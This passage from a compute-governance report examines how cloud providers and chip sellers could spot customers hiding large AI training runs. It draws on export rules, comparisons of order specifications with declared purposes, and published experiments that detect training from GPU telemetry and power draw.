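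The rule would not have required a report on the furniture-shop order. Reaching 10^26 operations in four months would take about 24,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed, six times as many as the company asked for. If the company were American, the executive order would have required it to report its own large runs, with no check by the provider. The government could not have stopped the run either. It could have told a provider to restrict a foreign customer's account, but only over malicious cyber activity.

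The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks also rested on Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect, but the government's main action on cloud customers in 2026 came through export controls.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the November 2026 rule

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS use licences and penalties to regulate remote access to controlled items, such as rented chips, as it does for exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate version has sponsors from both parties.

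By mid-November the bill had not passed the Senate, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that several lawmakers wanted to attach it, along with other chip bills, to the annual defence bill. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

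BIS issued its interim rule of November 2026 although the Remote Access Security Act had not passed. WilmerHale note that BIS had earlier argued for the Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and they find it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and WilmerHale take this attribution as a sign of disagreement within the government. A company challenging the rule in court could argue that existing law does not support all of it, but passing the Act would weaken that argument.

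Morrison Foerster notes that under the rule, data centres that already rent to restricted companies must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026 (by 17 February 2027) to continue. Because the rule also covers indirect access, a data centre that rents to a reseller has to find out who the reseller's customers are.

Unlike Egan and Heim's threshold, the rule's limit of about 750 H100s for restricted companies applies to computing capacity at any moment, regardless of how long it is used. At 40% of top speed, 750 H100s would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. A restricted company that rented 1,000 H100s for a week would exceed the limit, although it could not train a very large model in that time.

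ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. A data centre that rents 1,000 of its 8,000 H100s (12.5%) to a Chinese company would meet Nvidia's rule but exceed the BIS limit.

Most of the BIS rule concerns who uses the computing power and how much they get, so a provider can largely comply without judging what the customer will use it for. The exemption for recommender systems does depend on use because, as WilmerHale notes, it excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. A provider relying on the exemption therefore has a reason to check the order against the stated purpose, and to keep checking after the machines are running.

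### Customers with more than one provider

A compute provider knows only what a customer rents from it. If the furniture-shop company had ordered 1,000 GPUs from each of four providers, each provider would have seen a much less surprising order. But the company would have found it much harder to train one large model, because the four groups of GPUs would have had no fast links between them.

Heim and colleagues consider a customer who trains a model partly with one provider and then continues with another, so that neither sees the total amount of computing. They recommend that providers calculate the rate of computing as well as the total, because each provider can still see the rate. If the company rented its 4,000 GPUs from one provider for two months and then from another for two months, each would record half the FLOP, but both would see 4,000 GPUs working at once.

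*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing records as usable for monitoring today, but notes that they don't cover machines that a company owns or a customer's dealings with other providers. Some of the largest AI developers run their own data centres, so there may be no order to check. Others have close financial ties to their cloud provider. Heim and colleagues think that these developers and providers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and they recommend extra outside scrutiny.

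Using several providers is a weak red flag by itself. Honest customers do it to get a better price, find enough GPUs or keep working if one provider fails. The customer's combined order would be the useful figure, but no single provider can calculate it.

### Sharing information between providers

Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to identify customers who spread their purchases across several companies. They acknowledge that US competition law may restrict this, since the providers are rivals. But they cite statements by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats, and that a well-designed scheme would be unlikely to raise competition concerns. They ask the government to publish similar guidance for cloud providers, and suggest that Congress could also protect such sharing by law.

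The comparison with cybersecurity is only partly reassuring. A typical cyber threat warning describes an attacker's methods, but a warning about a split order would have to reveal how much a particular customer is buying from a competitor. That information is commercially valuable and much closer to what competition law is meant to keep rivals from exchanging, so guidance written for cyber threat warnings would not obviously cover it.

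Egan and Heim also suggest private set intersection as a technical safeguard. This cryptographic method lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. Two providers could each list their large customers and learn only which names appear on both lists. This would answer much of the privacy objection, because customers who use a single provider would stay hidden. The method works only if both providers record the customer under the same identity, so it depends on good checks of beneficial owners. After finding a match, the providers would still need to add up the customer's orders.

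Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers already exchange customer records with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. Pooling information about large AI orders would extend this practice, but customers who accepted such sharing as a protection against stolen credit cards may not accept it as a way to monitor their research.

Providers could instead report to a government office, which would add up the orders so that rival companies would not have to exchange information. To limit the intrusion, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This works for an order that looks suspicious by itself, but not for four orders that each look normal. To find those, the office would need routine reports on customers below the threshold, most of whom would be honest.

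Heim and colleagues expect legal challenges if US providers have to report on foreign customers. In similar cases, European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States for not protecting EU citizens' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would pass some of the information on to the US government.

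A customer could still go to a provider in a country outside the scheme. Heim and colleagues discuss allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that join. They warn that this could significantly damage the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners make the best chips.

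## Which specifications point to AI training

BIS, like Egan and Heim, wants orders compared with the customer's purpose, but none of them explains in detail which features fit which purpose. A seller can infer much of this from how each kind of job runs on the machines.

### Number and type of accelerators

Training a large model takes many accelerators. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 800 years to do 10^25 FLOP.

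Honest customers also buy accelerators by the thousand. In its performance projections for the H100, Nvidia (2022) assumed about 1,000 GPUs for climate modelling, about 1,000 for a particle-physics simulation, and roughly 500 to 16,000 for training language models. An order for 1,000 GPUs could therefore be for simulation or for AI training. At 16,000, the only plausible simulation customers are national laboratories, weather services and others that run the world's largest supercomputers, and a seller can usually recognise them.

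The exact number of GPUs in an order is a less useful sign of training than it may seem. Powers of two are convenient for dividing up a training run, but they can also come from buying hardware in standard units. Pure Storage, a maker of storage systems, describes a standard design for Nvidia's newer B300 servers that comes in units of 64 servers with eight GPUs each, so an order for eight units would contain 4,096 GPUs.

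The type of chip rules out some purposes. According to Nvidia, the H100 is for AI, scientific computing and data analysis, "but not graphics processing". Only two of the 66 processor blocks in the server version can do graphics work. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia's H100 Hopper Compute GPU Benchmarked in Games, Found Lacking* that the chip did poorly when testers ran games on it. It also has no hardware for encoding video, which a cloud gaming service needs to stream pictures to players. A company that orders H100s for cloud gaming should have to explain why.

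Specifications are less reliable for ruling out AI training, because an order for gaming GPUs may still be for that purpose. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that some customers have bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and linked them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms.

### Links inside a server and across a cluster

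Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, does not fit on one chip. Developers split such a model across several chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. In an H100 server, Nvidia's NVLink carries this traffic at up to 900 GB per second per GPU.

Fast links within a server or rack are poor evidence of training, because inference on a large model needs them too. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, but a server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of GPU memory, so running the model at that precision requires a second server. Scher and Thiergart (2024) make this point in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and add that inference becomes more efficient on larger groups of chips, perhaps around 128.

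Training and inference differ much more when they run across thousands of chips. In training, each group of chips usually holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every batch, the groups have to pool their gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change. In inference, each group can serve its own users without exchanging data with the others.

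Scher and Thiergart estimated the size of this difference because they wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that a data centre was not doing a large training run, without seeing its code. They proposed arranging the chips in "pods" of 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. Using Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart calculated how much data would pass into one pod:

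- **Training:** 405 billion gradients × 2 bytes, every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 GB per second. The pod would have to send out the same amount.
- **Inference:** 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second × 17 bits, or about 85 KB per second.

By this calculation, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth between pods as inference. The inference figure is rough because it applies only to text and assumes that 128 GPUs handle eight times as many tokens as the 16 that Meta tested, an assumption that Scher and Thiergart call a major source of error. But even if inference needed 100 times as much bandwidth as estimated, training would still need about 15,000 times as much as inference.

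This is good evidence that the cluster-wide network can be used to distinguish large training runs from inference when each pod holds a complete model. But it does not give sellers a speed above which an order becomes suspicious, because every modern data-centre network is far faster than 85 KB per second. Ordinary Ethernet cables carry at least 1 gigabit per second, more than 1,000 times as much.

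A more practical sign is a non-blocking network, which lets every server in a cluster of thousands send data at full speed at the same time. Developers pay for one because chips sit idle while they wait for gradients. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training would take about ten times as long if exchanging gradients took 60 seconds instead of almost no time.

Some scientific simulations need a similar network. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks, and each block has to exchange results with its neighbours at every time step. Film rendering and cryptocurrency mining don't need one, because each machine can work on its own. The network is a less reliable sign when training is spread over several sites, because the links between sites can be slower.

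### Memory, number formats and storage

Training a model takes much more memory than running inference on it. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, its gradient and other working values. Training Llama 3.1 405B this way takes about 6.5 TB, the memory of 81 H100s, while inference at 16 bits per parameter takes the memory of 11.

An order for thousands of chips includes far more memory in total than either training or inference requires. The 4,000 H100s in the furniture-shop order have 320 TB. A customer can also buy chips with more memory each, but this helps inference at least as much as training, because each chip can then hold data for more conversations at once.

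Number formats are more informative. Chips do arithmetic faster when each number is stored in fewer bits. AI training and inference mostly use 16 bits or fewer, while many scientific simulations need 64 because small rounding errors build up. Nvidia's preliminary figures for the H100 were about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 60 trillion at 64 bits. The 64-bit speed is still enough for serious scientific work, so an order for H100s is consistent with a declared purpose of simulation.

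An order for B300 servers is less consistent with climate modelling. The Blackwell Ultra GPUs in these servers are faster than H100s at low-precision arithmetic, but Nvidia cut their 64-bit speed to a little over 1 trillion operations per second, about a fiftieth of the H100's. A seller could reasonably ask why someone would buy thousands of them for climate modelling. The customer might reply that its software builds precise results out of many low-precision operations. It might also forecast the weather with a neural network, which it may have a legitimate need to train. The seller should check the exact hardware model, because not every recent product has this limitation. Nvidia describes its GB200 systems as suitable for both AI and high-performance computing, which includes simulation.

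Storage can help identify AI training mainly when an order includes too little for its stated use, because training text takes up little space. At 17 bits per token, the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.1 would fit in about 32 TB. The developer also needs room for regular saved copies of the model, and storage fast enough that saving them doesn't hold up the chips. A film studio may need much more space for scenes, textures and several versions of each frame.

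Fast storage alone does not indicate AI training. NetApp (2026) offers the same storage design for machine learning and for technical computing generally. If a studio orders thousands of GPUs but only 100 TB of storage, the seller can ask where the studio will store its film, though many studios already have storage.

### Power, cooling and length of rental

Power and cooling specifications are useful for BIS's check on whether a site can run the equipment, but they are little help in determining what the equipment is used for. A server at full load draws much the same power whether it is training a model, simulating a storm or mining cryptocurrency. Liquid cooling is also a weak sign of training because many of the densest racks now require it.

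A seller may learn slightly more from backup arrangements. A public chatbot has to keep working during a power cut, so its operator will usually want backup generators, spare servers and more than one internet connection. A training run can restart from its last saved copy, so it needs them less. If a company says it will run a public service from a site with none of these safeguards, it may be planning something else, or it may be a start-up saving money.

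The rental terms can be better evidence. A training run usually needs all its chips at the same time, in one place, for weeks or months. Demand for inference rises during the day, falls at night and continues for as long as the service does, so a customer might rent some machines long term and add others by the hour. Rendering and mining can stop and restart, so customers can save money by using spare machines that the provider may take back at short notice.

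An uninterrupted rental of exactly three months suits training better than running a chatbot. But when chips are scarce, a provider may rent large clusters only in fixed blocks, in which case customers who aren't hiding training will have the same contracts as those who are.

### Features the buyer chose

In several of these cases, the feature comes standard. If every server of a type has fast internal links, concealing and honest buyers of that server all get them, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A feature the buyer chose to pay extra for can be much stronger evidence.

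Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes NVLink as part of the B300 server and the network between servers as a separate component, with its own switches, cables and transceivers (which turn electrical signals into light). This network runs at 800 gigabits per second and is non-blocking.

Pure Storage describes two designs for the same servers, one using Ethernet and the other using InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. An order that specifies Ethernet can still be for training, because some Ethernet networks are fast enough. The seller should look at how many servers can exchange data at full speed, whichever network the buyer chooses.

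The buyer may not have deliberately chosen even a separate component. The buyer may have accepted the manufacturer's recommended design, or the cloud provider may connect all its H100s to the same fast network. To check, the seller can look at which alternatives it offered and what they would have cost.

Several features can also result from one decision, so a seller who counted them separately would exaggerate the evidence. For example, a film studio's order for H100s would appear to have two mismatches, fast 16-bit arithmetic that the studio doesn't need and too little graphics hardware, but both come from choosing that chip.

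The table applies this reasoning to six purposes a buyer might declare. The entries follow from how each job works, not from counts of real orders.

| Declared purpose | Features needed | Features of little use | Features often missing from a training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film rendering | Ray-tracing hardware, large shared storage | Non-blocking network across the cluster, most 16-bit arithmetic | Ray-tracing hardware, room for scenes and frames |
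| Scientific simulation | Often 64-bit arithmetic and a fast cluster network | Very low-precision arithmetic | Fast 64-bit arithmetic, if the chip is a B300 |
| Inference | Plenty of memory, fast links within groups of chips, good internet connections | One non-blocking network across thousands of chips | Backup capacity, sites near users, a long or flexible term |
| Cloud gaming | Graphics hardware, video encoders, sites near players | NVLink, cluster network, 64-bit arithmetic | Nearly everything the service needs |
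| Cryptocurrency mining | Cheap power, often specialised mining chips | Cluster network, large storage | Mining chips |
| Resale | Standard products that many customers want | A network designed for one building | Names of the final users |

Comparing an order with its stated use works best for gaming, mining and rendering, which have little need for a training cluster. It works much less well for simulation and inference. If the buyer plans to resell the hardware, the seller can't make the comparison until it knows who the final users are. However, an order for a complete network, with cables cut to length for a particular hall, suggests that the reseller already has a customer.

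A seller can also check a buyer's claim to be mining cryptocurrency. Bitcoin miners use chips that can only mine, and Ethereum, once the main currency for miners with GPUs, stopped using mining in 2022. Baker and colleagues also note that mining produces outputs that an outsider can verify quickly and with near-certainty. A miner can therefore prove what its machines have been doing without giving anyone access to them, but only once they are running.

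### A film-rendering order

Suppose a visual-effects company asks a cloud provider for 4,096 H100s for 90 days, all in one building and on a non-blocking network, and says it will use them to render a film.

A renderer usually works on each frame separately, so a studio can divide a film among thousands of machines that never communicate. The cluster network would be almost useless for this job, and the provider offers the same GPUs with a slower, cheaper network. The H100 is also a strange choice. It can render images with its general-purpose processors, but it lacks the dedicated ray-tracing hardware that speeds up simulating light. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre GPU from the same period, has that hardware. The studio has also asked for only 100 TB of storage.

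The number of GPUs is another reason to question the order. Over 90 days, 4,096 GPUs provide about 8.8 million GPU-hours. A two-hour film at 24 frames per second has 172,800 frames, so the studio would have about 51 GPU-hours per finished frame. At the earlier assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rental would cost about $22 million. That is a lot of computing for one film, even though studios render frames many times as directors change their minds, but a large studio may have several films in production.

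The provider can then calculate what the same order could do as a training cluster:

4,096 accelerators × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 40% × 90 days ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The second number is the H100's top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. The 40% may be slightly low, since Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches around 50%, which would raise the total to 1.6 × 10^25. Both totals are above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the lower one is about a third of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

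An honest studio with the same GPUs would have the same total capacity, so the total does not make the declaration less likely to be true. The evidence of a mismatch is the choice of chip and network, the small amount of storage and the number of GPU-hours. These have several innocent explanations, and the provider can test each with a question.

| Innocent explanation | Question to ask | Answer that would help |
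|---|---|---|
| Graphics GPUs were unavailable | Which GPUs did you try to get, and which rendering software will you use? | The software runs on H100s, and other suppliers confirm the shortage |
| The effects include water or smoke, which can need many linked GPUs | How many GPUs does one simulation use? | A number that accounts for the network ordered |
| The studio will train its own image-generating model | What will the model do, and how much of the rental will training take? | A specific project, and a corrected declaration |
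| The studio keeps its film on its own storage | Where is it, and how will the data reach the GPUs? | An existing system with a fast enough connection |
| The studio will rent out spare time | Who will use it, and for what? | Named customers the provider can check |
| An employee copied a standard cluster design | Would you take a slower network at a lower price? | Yes |

Offering a slower, cheaper network is a particularly good test because the provider doesn't need to know anything about films. A studio that only wants to render frames should be happy to save the money. A studio that refuses may still have a good reason, such as water simulations, so the provider can ask why.

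If the studio says it will train an image-generating model, the order makes sense but the original declaration was incomplete. The studio is a false positive if it did not mean to hide the training. The provider might still have to find out how large the model will be, because a studio's image model would probably need much less than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the same company had declared a scientific simulation, both the network and the H100's 64-bit arithmetic would have fitted that purpose. The provider would then have to ask whether this customer was likely to run such a simulation. Baker and colleagues call this a sanity check, and give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. The hardware can run them, but they are an unlikely use for such a company. Baker and colleagues also suggest that users can run non-AI work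 on chips that are not specialised for AI, which would avoid the question. For many simulations that would be slower and more expensive, so a scientist's refusal to do it is only weak evidence of concealed AI training.

### Records from other suppliers

A hardware seller may see only part of an order, because the customer can buy the servers from one company and the network from another. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use the public statements and private documents of data-centre suppliers to help find hidden AI data centres, which contain many specialised components besides chips. A state that hid a data centre underwater, for example, would probably have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one there.

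They list this among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider too limited or too easy to evade to rely on alone. They also have hidden buildings in mind. When the building is known and only its use is in doubt, most component records help little, because ordinary data centres also buy transformers, generators and chillers.

Records of network equipment are more useful. Connecting 4,096 H100s in one non-blocking network takes about 320 switches with 64 ports each, while connecting them in eight separate groups of 512 takes about 192. A company that knows how many GPUs and switches a cluster has can therefore estimate how much of it could work on one task. The estimate would not be exact, because customers also buy spares and plan for expansion.

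The chip seller may have one number and the switch seller the other. To combine them, the sellers would have to share commercial information about a customer or report it to a government office, as cloud providers would with split orders. The combined record could reveal a training-style network that neither order shows alone. It could also clear a customer who appeared to have ordered no network.

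### Large models and reinforcement learning since 2025

Scher and Thiergart's calculation assumes a complete model fits inside one pod of 128 chips. Some developers now spread a model across more chips to serve it to users. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it generated text with its V3 model on groups of at least 320 GPUs. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Those networks sit on different GPUs, so data about every token has to travel between servers many times.

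This traffic is much heavier than the text going in and out. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, Llama 3.1 405B internally represents each token as 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, which is about 15,000 times the size of the token itself. The model has 126 layers. If a pod had to send this data out after every layer, at 40,000 tokens per second, the traffic would be about 165 GB per second, more than the 131 GB per second they calculated for training. Nobody would serve this particular model that way, but the example shows that the 1.5-million-fold gap depends on keeping each copy of the model inside one pod.

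A fast network across a few hundred GPUs is normal for large-scale inference in 2026. A fast network across several thousand is still more than a single copy of most models needs, though operators may want one so they can alternate between training and inference on the same cluster. If a company declares that a cluster is for inference but orders a non-blocking network for 4,000 GPUs, the mismatch is weaker evidence of concealed training than it would have been in 2024.

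Most of a cluster used for reinforcement learning could look like an ordinary inference service, because so much of this kind of training is inference. The groups of chips that generate the answers need little contact with each other, but they need regular copies of the updated model. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a new copy every ten minutes would average about 1.4 GB per second for each group, around a hundredth of Scher and Thiergart's training figure. Chips also tend to use less of their top speed when they generate text, so the 40% in the capacity calculation may be too high for reinforcement learning.

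Heim and colleagues warned that the technical signs of training would shift in this way as models and algorithms changed, and recommended that providers and regulators keep their methods up to date. A seller who uses a table like the one above would have to update it too.

These changes mostly affect orders declared as inference. Film rendering, cloud gaming and mining still have no use for a non-blocking network across thousands of GPUs. For inference, the quantity ordered may now be a better check than the network, since a seller can compare it with the service's intended number of users.

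Scher and Thiergart report that in Meta's tests, 16 GPUs generated about 1,000 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, the 4,000 GPUs in the furniture-shop order could generate 250,000 tokens per second, or about 108 million replies a day if each reply took 200 tokens. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but even at 5,000 tokens per reply, the GPUs could produce more than 4 million replies a day. A company that buys enough for its busiest hour will have spare capacity the rest of the time, but the provider could still ask how many customers the furniture shops have.

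## Experiments on recognising training after delivery

To test red flags properly, a researcher would take orders from both honest buyers and buyers concealing training, and count how many of each the flags caught. The main preprint archive for AI research does not appear to hold such a test for chip or cloud orders. Companies and governments may have run tests and published them elsewhere or kept them private.

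Companies that make DNA to order face a similar screening problem. *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes a way to screen their orders for dangerous proteins. The screener scores a set of examples whose danger is known, then sets its threshold so that the expected share of dangerous orders it misses stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%. *CRC-Screen* concludes that cutting this limit by a factor of ten will take a larger and better set of examples rather than a better screener. Someone screening accelerator orders would need a similar set of past orders whose real use was known. That set would be harder to build, because an order for 4,000 GPUs doesn't show what the buyer will run on them, whereas a DNA order contains the sequence itself.

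Researchers have instead tested the next step, checking whether equipment is being used as its buyer declared. Heim and colleagues' proposal for cloud providers depends on software that can do this. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Researchers published some of these rates between June and November.

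### Why training leaves a trace

In inference, data moves through the model in one direction, called the forward pass, to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the model's error, and an update, which changes the parameters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as just processing it.

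A GPU at full load can draw similar power whether it is training a model or running one, so the pattern of power use over time is more useful than the level for telling the two apart. During training, a GPU draws relatively little power while updating the model's weights, because it spends most of that step moving data in and out of memory. In a large cluster, the GPUs also compute together and then stop to exchange gradients, which can make the whole site's power use dip about once a second. GPUs serving a chatbot usually don't dip together like this, because requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work.

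Rahman and Tajdari also checked whether one fixed figure could replace observation over time. The figure was the amount of arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. They chose 286 difficult set-ups on an H100, none of which involved training, and 101 of these had figures within the range for training.

### Readings from the GPU

Rahman and Tajdari used standard software to take nine readings from Nvidia GPUs once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, how much data went into and out of the GPU, power use, temperature and two clock speeds. None of the readings included the customer's code, data or model.

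Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU. About 62% of the runs were training and 25% were inference. The rest included rendering, scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines. They count 162 distinct workloads, although their breakdown by category adds up to 149.

Rahman and Tajdari used most of the runs to build a classifier, a program that sorts readings into training and everything else, and tested it on runs they had held back. It classified 98.2% of 30-second sets of readings correctly, missing 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work. When they left one GPU model out of the data used to build the classifier, it still identified undisguised work on that model with at least 99.4% accuracy. This would help a provider that has just bought a new generation of chips.

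The classifier did less well on disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, each with a classifier that had not been trained on that family. Detection averaged 92%, but was only 43% for the hardest family, which they had designed with inside knowledge of an earlier classifier.

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is what the furniture-shop company says it will do. Its chatbot might therefore trigger the classifier more or less often than the 3.06% false-positive rate they measured. Their largest machines had eight GPUs, while the company's order would fill 500 such machines. They expect large training runs to remain easy to recognise because the GPUs have to communicate so much. Their classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs, but all of those GPUs were in one server.

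### A probe on the power cable

The built-in readings come through software, so someone who controls the machine could falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the cable that powers an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for language models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

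Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training under four kinds of disguise. They tested a classifier on each kind after fitting it to examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, depending on the language model, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. In the examples for which they report the effect on speed, the disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

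The inference in these recordings consisted of reading prompts, without generating replies. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings from the same model of GPU. One caught every run in which training shared the GPU with inference, but also labelled all of his honest prompt-reading as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt-reading, but completely missed one of the runs with hidden training. Kimpson used a much smaller language model and a somewhat different measuring set-up, and those changes were enough to make the original 97% a poor guide to the classifiers' performance.

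### A meter for the whole site

An inspector is more likely to get access to a building's power supply than to the cable of every GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what a meter on the building's supply could detect. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one. For training, they used other researchers' model of power use, which was based on published measurements. They wrote the model of power use during inference themselves and had no real recordings to check it against.

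The method looks for the rhythm of training and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. If the operator doesn't try to hide the training, the method detects at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a small test on real hardware, training a model to the same standard took 93% more computing with the disguise than without it.

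The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of inference that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. In a separate test, they tried three detection rules on five loads that were not training, and each rule labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time. The loads were an inference service that received requests at regular intervals, a non-AI program with a similar cycle, the regular switching of a power controller, and two loads that did most of the arithmetic of training without producing a trained model. They add that processing a large batch of material offline may also have a regular rhythm. An honest company that runs its inference this way could therefore be flagged as training nearly every time.

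A power meter is much less useful for measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computing as large as the machine's entire declared capacity. Re-running the declared work reduced this uncertainty considerably.

### Access, privacy and scale

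| | GPU readings | Current probe | Site power meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Who must cooperate | The cloud provider, or the owner if the buyer owns the machines | Whoever controls access to the machines | Whoever controls access to the power supply |
| What the checker sees | Nine readings from each GPU | One GPU's current in fine detail | Power use of the whole site |
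| Scale tested | Up to eight GPUs in one server | One GPU | Simulation only |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 97% accuracy across three classes | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms |

Cloud providers are best placed to use the GPU readings because they control the machines. A company that sells hardware doesn't have that access after delivery. When the buyer owns the GPUs, the results hold only if the chips can protect their readings from tampering, and nobody has yet built that protection.

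The probe is harder to fool, but it may also reveal more about the customer's work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of AI models, and even users' text. A customer worried about trade secrets would have good reason to object to a probe that records millions of measurements a second. That rate may be unnecessary, since Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy fell only from 97% to 95% when they kept one measurement in 256.

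A site meter reveals the least about any one customer because it measures only the site's total power use. For the same reason, a provider with many customers could not use it to tell which of them was training. It would suit an inspector checking a building that a government has declared to be for inference only.

### Setting the threshold

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability that the GPU is training, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the provider acts. A lower threshold catches more hidden training but also flags more legitimate work. The table illustrates this with a middle row close to their result and two invented rows.

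| Flag the job if the probability is above | Hidden training caught | Honest work flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.8% | 15% | 7 |
| 50% | 99% | 3% | 33 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.5% | 180 |

A flag at the highest threshold is much stronger evidence of training, but that threshold misses one hidden run in ten. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a low threshold and accept more false positives, and a cloud provider to set a higher one to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

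Observing for longer can reduce both kinds of mistake. A site meter that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over each day and raised an alarm only when enough evidence had built up. This method produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work.

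### Applying the results to orders

The same trade-off applies to order screening. A seller that questions every order with one weak mismatch will catch more concealed training than one that waits for three strong mismatches, but it will also trouble a larger number of honest customers. However, the seller has only one order to judge, so it cannot reduce its mistakes by combining 288 repeated observations.

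The error rates from these experiments do not apply to orders. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% is the share of readings from inference and other non-training work that their classifier mistook for training. An order contains none of those readings, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how often a seller checking chip counts and networks would wrongly flag honest buyers. Most of the runs in their experiment were training, whereas orders that conceal training are probably rare, so even at the same error rates a much larger share of flags would probably be false.

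Detecting training is also not enough to show concealment. If a customer openly orders a cluster for training and then trains a model on it, the classifier should report training even though the customer has done nothing wrong. The provider has to compare the result with the declared purpose to identify a mismatch.

The provider must also consider the scale of the training. The furniture-shop company might reasonably spend an afternoon adjusting its chatbot on a new product catalogue, and the classifier should report that as training too. The provider therefore learns little if it finds the pattern on eight GPUs for three hours, but finding it on all 4,000 for a month is strong evidence that the order was not just for a chatbot.

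Anyone who does test red flags on orders could learn from these experiments to include honest orders that might look suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues' detection rules had a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary inference, but at least 97% on five other loads that were not training. A test of order screening that used only tidy orders from well-known companies could similarly understate the false-positive rate. It would also need orders from start-ups that filled in forms badly and from customers who bought whatever was in stock.

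### Clearing an honest customer

Suppose the film studio in the earlier example gives plausible answers about its order, but the provider still has doubts. The provider could accept the order on condition that it may take the nine GPU readings during the rental. If the studio is rendering, the readings should usually support its account, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly classified 96.9% of the non-training work.

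A clean result could be very strong evidence in the studio's favour. The classifier passes 96.9% of honest work and only 1.1% of training, so a clean result is about 88 times as likely if the studio is honest as if it is training. But this assumes that any hidden training is like the training in the experiment as a whole. The classifier missed 57% of training that used the hardest family of disguises, which lowers the ratio to 1.7. Disguise weakens a flag less, lowering its likelihood ratio from 32 to 14 if the false-positive rate stays the same. A clean result is therefore useful for clearing a customer that probably has no reason to disguise its work, but it would not settle a serious suspicion about a sophisticated one.

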